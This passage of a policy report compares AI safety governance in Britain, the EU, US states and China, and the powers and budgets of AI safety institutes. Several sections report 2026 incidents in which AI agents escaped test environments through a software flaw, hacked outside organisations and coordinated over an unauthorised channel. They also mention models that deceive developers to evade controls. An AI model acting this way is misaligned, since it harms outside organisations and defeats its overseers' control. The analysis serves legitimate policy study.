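| CMA | Act on a breach of competition or consumer law | Act on a breach of competition or consumer law |
| Ofcom | Nothing about the electricity supply | Act only on services covered by online safety or telecoms law |
| FCA and MHRA | Nothing | Nothing |
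| AISI | Offer technical advice | Test the model if the developer agrees |

The operator could also sue the developer for negligence or breach of contract, but the contract might limit the developer's liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A lawsuit would also come too late to prevent the first blackout.

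No regulator is responsible for the model itself. None had to decide beforehand whether it was reliable enough for a control room. The operator had to make that judgement, although the developer knew far more about the model's failures. If the developer's own tests had shown the same error, no general law would have obliged it to warn Ofgem. If hospitals and water companies were using the same model, Ofgem could not order the developer to withdraw it, and each regulator would have to deal with its own sector.

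The gap is wider if the operator never bought the product, for example if an agent escapes from the developer's test environment and breaks into the operator's network. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan, described real incidents that summer in which agents reached external systems. The affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions.

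Ofgem might therefore find that the operator had done everything required of it. The main hacking offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 require intent and knowledge, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the developer intended the intrusion. A large blackout could happen without a clear breach of any rule that a British regulator enforces.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in October 2026, would close part of this gap. The text that the government introduced in November 2025 would let regulators designate important suppliers to essential services and impose security duties on them. Ofgem might be able to designate the developer in the first version of the blackout, but not in the second, because there the developer supplied nothing to the operator.

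The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage, including through disruption of the energy supply. Ministers could probably use these regulations to shut down a data centre in Britain, but could not enforce them against a developer running the model on servers abroad.

### The end of the technology department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost immediately. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 July, though the newsletter informationmatters placed the break-up in August.

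The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, describes where the department's work went. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Science and innovation went to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety and telecoms went to the culture department.

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce within a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets the Taskforce's aims as transforming public services and promoting growth. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan leads it and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant.

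The AI Taskforce was modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit from the Covid-19 pandemic with clear accountability to the prime minister. But that unit had the measurable goal of obtaining vaccines. The AI Taskforce's success will be easiest to measure by growth and the adoption of AI in public services, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that its staff will put safety second if the two conflict. Having AISI in the same part of government could counteract this, since AISI's experts can warn the people who set AI strategy.

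The fact sheet does not say who took over the central function. The Cabinet Office most likely did, but this is an inference from its taking over AI strategy. The regulators answer to or work with several other departments. Soon after the change, it was not yet known which department would sponsor the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, so a new coordinator would have to find out who oversees some of the regulators it coordinates.

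Critics thought the reorganisation would make responsibility less clear. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop argues that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister now works across two departments, the Cabinet Office and the business department. Dunlop acknowledges that DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of government, but she thinks it was beginning to work well.

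The Institute of Directors, which represents business leaders, was less certain. In *After DSIT*, it welcomed Narayan's promotion and thought that moving AI closer to the centre of government might make it easier to coordinate AI policy with other areas, such as energy and employment. But it also warned that he had lost the budget and staff of a dedicated department, and asked who could now settle disputes between competing priorities.

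Narayan is the minister who most clearly answers to Parliament for AI risk. He made the September statement on the escaped agents, and two Commons committees questioned him that month. The chair of the Commons science committee asked him in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what the rules were for reporting such incidents. Narayan (2026) told the chair of the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

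Narayan's seniors share some of the responsibility. Louise Haigh became Minister for the Cabinet Office in July, according to *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), and the prime minister can overrule both ministers. If a model caused a blackout, the energy secretary would also have to answer for the electricity supply. Narayan could explain why the government had no power over the developer, but no minister could have used ordinary regulatory powers to stop the model's release.

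The reorganisation is only weak evidence for Hood's theory that governments reshuffle responsibilities so that nobody in office has to answer for earlier decisions. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, lost her job, but Narayan had been a junior minister in DSIT since September 2025. The human rights committee noted this continuity, which gives Parliament at least one person to question about the old department's actions.

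The funding Narayan listed in September fits the prediction that cyber defence attracts the most support. It included £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million for resilience in the wider economy. A separate £115 million was for two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents caused by AI agents. The incident programme is evidence against the prediction that no one would plan for loss of control, although being able to respond to incidents does not give the government the power to prevent them.

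### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety:

1. No definition of unacceptable harms or of how much risk is tolerable.
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too few controls on training, on containment and on companies' internal use of models before release.
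5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

Half of these gaps (the second, third, fifth, sixth and tenth) mostly concern what the government can find out. Britain's most obvious source of information is AISI, but the committee pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI considers a model more dangerous than its developer does.

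The incidents of summer 2026 are strong evidence of the fourth gap. Narayan told Parliament that all of them began in testing or development environments. In one case, agents exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel over several days. British regulators deal with AI mostly at the point of use, so they can entirely miss a system that acts dangerously before anyone has bought it.

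Those incidents are less conclusive evidence on whether new law is needed. Some test environments were badly configured, and in some cases the developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Narayan said existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Ministers could take this as a reason either to rely on better guidance or to make known precautions compulsory.

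The seventh gap is the clearest failure of authority, because the developer makes the final decision on a release. The committee wanted that decision to rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can switch off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies on other people's computers. The committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models and that most advanced models come from companies based in the United States or China. A British law could control the use of an open model in Britain but might have little influence over its release.

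Some of the evidence on whistleblowers came from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who told a hearing on 13 October that they had resigned over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and senior officials. People who resigned may be more worried than colleagues who stayed, but most of the gaps are legal powers or duties that are missing whether or not these witnesses are right about the danger.

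The committee recommended a mixture of laws, including a duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The government has until mid-January 2027 to reply, because by convention it answers select committees within two months. On 30 November the prime minister published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), but he addressed it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, and it is not the formal reply to the report on the ten gaps. The government had already missed the mid-November deadline for answering the human rights committee, which had called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

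### The case for the sectoral approach

The government still defends regulating AI according to the context in which it is used. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office in September 2026, said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, which allows "targeted action where required". In January, Narayan pointed to the data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules that already apply to AI. These rules matter for most everyday harms. A new AI regulator would still need the MHRA's expertise to judge a medical device, or Ofgem's to judge a control room.

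Another argument is that fixed rules could quickly become outdated. A government witness told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the way AI was developing, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness preferred building expertise in government and schemes that let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. A narrow law could avoid some of this problem. For example, a duty to report serious incidents need not specify how developers build their models.

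According to Wired-Gov, the Commons science committee also concluded in May 2024 that the sectoral model was right, but that the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers. Many critics would likewise keep the existing regulators for particular uses of AI, but want additional rules for developers.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to add that layer. The Conservative government accepted in 2024 that binding requirements would probably be necessary, and Labour promised them. Officials had listed AI as a chronic risk in the 2023 National Risk Register, and in September 2026 Narayan warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if capabilities advanced faster than people's ability to control them. The main duty was still unassigned despite these warnings, which supports the theories of unowned risk. Uncertainty about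 which rules would work is another explanation, but it explains the delay in 2024 better than the continuing lack of even an incident-reporting duty in late 2026.

Ministers also argue that new laws achieve little if the state lacks the skill to enforce them. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, gave the example of Britain's factory inspectorate, which the government created in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little. It began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but also to rely on scientific expertise and institutions such as AISI. The example supports his case for hiring experts, but the 1833 act also gave inspectors the right to enter working factories and question the people inside, whereas AISI's staff need a company's agreement to test its model.

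## The European Union, US states and China: what their laws assign and to whom

The European Union has come closer than the United States or Britain to making one body responsible for catastrophic AI risk by law. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing rules on the most capable models. Three US states have passed laws aimed at the companies that build such models, but these laws mostly require disclosure. China's regulators have strong powers over AI services, and its main rules divide the work among at least eight departments.

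### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and has four further duties:

- test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would
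- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties cover loss of control, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among the large-scale harms that developers must address, along with cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. This is evidence against the prediction that lawmakers would leave loss of control out. The EU also adopted compulsory powers before any AI catastrophe, which the theories did not predict, perhaps partly because most of the companies affected are American and European politicians had less growth at home to lose. But France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules for these models in late 2023, partly to protect their own start-ups.

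### The AI Office's powers

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which can demand documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to the source code. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

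Under Article 93, the Commission "may" request these measures, so it can also decide not to. A recall would apply only to the European market and would leave the model running on servers in the United States. The Commission must also evaluate a model before it can demand that the developer reduce a systemic risk, so that power is poorly suited to an emergency lasting hours. National governments remain responsible for national security, and the Act exempts AI systems built exclusively for military or security purposes.

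The AI Office and national authorities share supervision of AI systems, the products built on models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the Office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for systems in several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure. If an AI agent caused a blackout in Europe, a national authority would examine the system in the control room and the AI Office would examine the model. No British regulator has the job of examining the model.

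The amendment also reduces the danger that each authority waits for another to act. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to intervene, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The amendment lets Office staff enter business premises in Europe and seal records, but only when supervising systems. It postponed the Act's provisions on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the Office's powers over models.

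The amendment also promises the Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. A campaign group's report had judged its projected staffing and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### Four months of enforcement

The Office's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. During that year its staff held technical talks with developers, which the European Commission still describes as "a first tool of choice". On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports that more than 30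 companies received them.

The Office's first difficult case involved the agents that escaped from tests that summer. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

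On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Huxiu commentary calls this a structural gap, since a developer might have no duties for a dangerous model that it never intended to release. But developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. Stanciuc also reports that people familiar with the case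 argue the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the narrower reading is right, the EU has much the same gap as Britain in its controls on training and internal use.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, although one of the main Illinois duties starts in January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

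California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below societal breakdown. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

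Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, but no state office has to approve it. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, and so can Illinois, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers are therefore legally bound by what they promise in their frameworks, but they decide how much to promise.

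| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $3 million per violation |
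| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None |

These penalties are small for a frontier company. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 100 times the Illinois maximum for one violation.

The incident reports might not cover events like those of summer 2026. In New York, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose agent hacked another company without injuring anyone might not have to report it.

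The state laws cover unreleased models more clearly than EU law does. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Illinois requires similar summaries, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Wilson's theory of core missions suggests that the agencies receiving this information may not do much with it. California's emergency office mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and its staff could reasonably see a report about a deceptive model as someone else's responsibility. New York's new office has a better chance of developing expertise, because the RAISE Act is its only responsibility and it can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).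 But its parent department supervises banks and insurers. An earlier version of the act would have sent some of the paperwork to the state's homeland security division instead.

That earlier version also required annual independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. New York later dropped the audits, and Illinois became the first state to require them. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to send the state a redacted copy of the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

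In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which has no such requirement.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws, but so far has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself,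 so these laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

Preemption could make responsibility clearer if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal duty. If Congress cancelled them without replacing them, developers would no longer have their main legal duties in the United States to report catastrophic risks, leaving a mandate gap. New York's office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, which probably makes cancellation without replacement less likely.

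### China's departments and the party above them

China had no general AI statute at the end of 2025. Its main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. On paper, Article 16 spreads responsibility across the departments for cyberspace, development and reform, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting and publishing, each of which must supervise generative AI services according to its own duties.

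In practice the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads. The Cybersecurity Law makes it responsible for coordinating network security across government. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A ministry that ignores the CAC may therefore be ignoring Xi's own commission, which gives the CAC far more influence than Britain's central function has over British regulators. The other main departments have narrower roles:

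- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, regulates telecoms and helps set technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research ethics. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of another party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission.
- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports of sensitive technology.

China's Interim Measures give its officials powers that British and American officials lack. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Officials can also inspect a service, ask how the company trained the model, and order the company to suspend the service.

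However, these checks are mostly about content. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to test, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not a model escaping human control. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, much like the EU's research exemption. Separate ethics rules from 2023 do cover research, and require an expert review of highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that put safety or health at risk.

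In September 2025, Chinese technical bodies working under the CAC's guidance published an AI safety framework that covers loss of control, but the framework is not binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits "the state" to strengthening AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, without specifying which department is responsible.

### The five tests applied to Brussels, the states and Beijing

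| Test | EU | US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The Commission supervises developers' duties, which include loss of control | Offices receive reports, and attorneys general enforce the laws | The CAC coordinates, and other departments act within their own fields |
| Authority | Can demand access and remove a model from the EU market | Fines, but no power to stop a release | Can inspect and suspend public services |
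| Money | Adequate resources promised, subject to the budget | Existing emergency agencies, and a new office in New York | Large ministries, but little public information on spending for this risk |
| Information | Compulsory reports, with a dispute over unreleased models | Reports and summaries, some covering internal use | Assessments before public launch, mostly of content |
| Answerability | A named commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, answers to the European Parliament | Elected attorneys general and governors | Officials answer upwards to the party |

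The Commission comes closest to passing all five tests, which shows that a legislature can give one body most of what a risk owner needs. But it is responsible only for models on the European market. If a model escaped control on American servers and attacked European hospitals, national cyber agencies and interior ministries would have to respond, and the AI Act does not put the Commission in command of them.

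It is also hard to predict from a law's text how officials will use it. The Commission might not use Article 93 to withdraw an American model that European companies depended on, especially if Washington threatened to retaliate. Uuk describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

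Enforcement is even harder to judge where the records are secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This keeps details of security flaws from attackers, but if the state announced receiving only two reports in a year, outsiders could not easily tell whether few incidents had occurred or companies had failed to report them.

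## What AI safety institutes may do, and with what money and staff

The main American and British testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, are AI safety institutes, government research teams that measure what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work. They have to ask for access to a model, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides Britain that have set up an AI safety institute.

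### How an institute works

Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so an institute has to negotiate access with each company. The institute's staff then test the model remotely, sometimes with the safeguards switched off to see its full abilities. Institutes can test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without the developers' cooperation.

The AI Security Institute uses two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks measure specific hacking skills at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with security weaknesses, measure whether a model can plan and complete a long attack by itself. Ranges are closer to real attacks, in which an early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

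Testers can report a flaw privately to the developer, which gives it time to fix the flaw before criminals find out. They can also brief officials or publish their findings, as the American centre did for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged its general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. Officials who set export controls could estimate from this that the best open models were four to six months behind. But the centre finished the assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the release, when it was too late to recall the model.

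Institutes also help other parts of government with their own tests. The American centre chairs the TRAINS taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

### New names and missions

AISI began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the Labour government changed "Safety" to "Security" and told the institute to concentrate on serious threats such as cyber attacks, weapons and crime rather than bias or free speech. It moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, although at the end of November its website still described it as part of the abolished science department.

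The American institute also dates from November 2023. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, considers the centre's 2025 renaming more than cosmetic because it moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The centre's work seems to have changed less. Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that it kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano,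 who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

### What the institutes cannot do

No statute names either institute or sets out its duties, so each has a duty to test models only because its superiors have told it to. CAISI works under NIST's general powers and the Commerce Secretary's instructions, so a new secretary could change its mission or close it without asking Congress. AISI is a team within a government department, and ministers have similar freedom to change or close it.

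If an institute's testers find that an unreleased model would help a novice make a nerve agent, they can tell the developer and their own government. They cannot order the developer to fix the model or delay its release, or penalise it for refusing to let them test the next one. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal obligation to listen to the American centre. By contrast, the car safety regulator can order a recall. It also crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes.

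A foreign government can interrupt an institute's access to models too. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The British government had no legal power to require access. Even a statute might not have helped much, since the developers and their servers were mostly in the United States.

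### Budgets and staff

The figures below come from different years and cover different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide to scale. Dollar conversions are approximate.

| Body | Date | Annual money | Staff | Power over developers or operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | 2026 | $10m appropriation, plus $5m from a two-year loan | Less than a third of AISI's | None |
| AISI (UK) | 2025 | £66m ($88m) | More than 100 technical staff | None |
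| EU AI Office | 2024–25 | No separate annual figure; about €46m ($50m) to start up | More than 125 | Can demand access, and the Commission can fine developers or withdraw a model |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50m over five years, or about $7m a year | Small core office that relies on outside researchers | None |
| Aviation safety branch of the FAA (US) | 2024 | About $1.7bn | About 7,500 | Can ground aircraft and revoke certificates |
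| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | 2024 | About $940m | About 2,800 | Can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor |

Published comparisons of CAISI's and AISI's budgets differ mainly in whether they count a loan to CAISI. The Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, lent CAISI $10 million over two years. Transformer adds half of that to CAISI's annual appropriation, making $15 million, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times as much. ABC News counts only the $10 million appropriation and puts it at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The two comparisons imply similar budgets for AISI, just under $90 million and about $80 million.

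AISI also has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, so its budget per employee is somewhat less than twice as large. The difference could reflect spending on computing and on grants to outside researchers. Salaries probably don't explain much of it, since AISI pays less than private companies do.

The gap in resources between the two governments is smaller than these budgets suggest. CAISI can draw on the National Security Agency and the nuclear laboratories through its taskforce, and those bodies pay their own staff. AISI can use government supercomputers funded from other budgets. The AI Office's headcount includes people who promote European AI, so its safety team is smaller than the total.

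The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is harder to interpret, because the FAA has to inspect thousands of aircraft, airlines and factories, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The cost of overseeing each site is a better comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised 94 power reactors in 2024 at about $10 million per reactor, which is as much as CAISI's whole appropriation. That figure is somewhat too high, because the commission also regulates nuclear waste and medical materials. The commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, which an institute that issues no licences cannot easily do.

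A testing team would need less money than a regulator with inspectors, lawyers and an enforcement branch. The figures are therefore better evidence that neither government has built a regulator for frontier models than that AISI or CAISI is too small for its present job.

### CAISSI's changes of leadership in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he was out after four days. A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still in the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk's summary, however, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

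His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, referred to reports that the White House had ousted both men. The claim about Fall is less certain, because the department had announced only that he resigned.

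Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, also became acting director of the centre, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). He still held both posts in early November, so CAISSI had gone more than three months without a dedicated director.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed his order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while officials carried out Trump's order. That order made the government's cyber benchmark secret, so officials had some reason to check what the centre planned to publish.

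The halt was not complete, since the assessment of GLM-5.2 and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) both came out after it. The second report found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. Both reports concerned Chinese models, which is consistent with the administration's wish to protect American companies, but two reports are too few to show that this is a policy.

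Khanna's (2026) letter cited reporting that the centre had stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship in its reports on Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study these subjects and publish its evaluations as appropriate.

Republicans objected to the halt too. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that its public findings helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it to work with the centre.

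Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, with a copy to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Khanna wrote directly to Lutnick. The difference suggests that it was unclear who was responsible for the centre, though members of Congress may choose recipients for political reasons.

### Who the centre reports to

Budd may have chosen the more useful office to address. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to manage the centre jointly with him. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November ABC News described a looser, informal reporting arrangement.

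Critics see a loss of independence. A tester whose manager works for the president may find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or may soften the report without being asked. The critics who spoke to ABC News feared that officials would alter or withhold findings to please the industry. Burns's removal and the halt to publication make this fear more credible, although no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result.

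Others think that CAISI could gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president, since it had little of either before. Transformer reports that the centre tested Anthropic's models before the government restricted them in 2026, but that its evaluations seem to have made little difference to the decision. Independent evaluations don't protect anyone if officials ignore them. Lutnick's invitation is also some evidence against a White House takeover, since the centre's own department asked for the help.

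CAISI's staff might have more say over decisions while, at the same time, the public learns less about what they found. The informal arrangement is the worst for accountability, because Lutnick remains responsible on paper while other people may be giving the instructions. A written order naming one supervisor would fix that problem but would not settle how independent the testers should be.

Carpenter's theory of reputation suggests another drawback. CAISI has some of the broad support that he thought an autonomous agency needs, from a Republican senator, a Democratic congressman and OpenAI, which has called for increasing its funding. But outsiders find it hard to recognise expertise they cannot see, so the centre's reputation may now depend on officials with security clearances.

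### AISI's influence without powers

AISI has much closer links to the rest of its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their computers. AISI can measure how well a new model attacks networks, and the NCSC can use the result in its advice to hospitals and banks. Neither AISI nor the NCSC is a regulator, so the partnership helps them spread warnings but doesn't give them the power to stop a model.

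Personal connections help give AISI influence. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director, according to Transformer. This influence can disappear quickly when people change jobs or a new prime minister takes office.

AISI also affects what companies do. Developers often publish a system card, which describes a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Transformer reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that its American counterpart found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of flaws in models before release.

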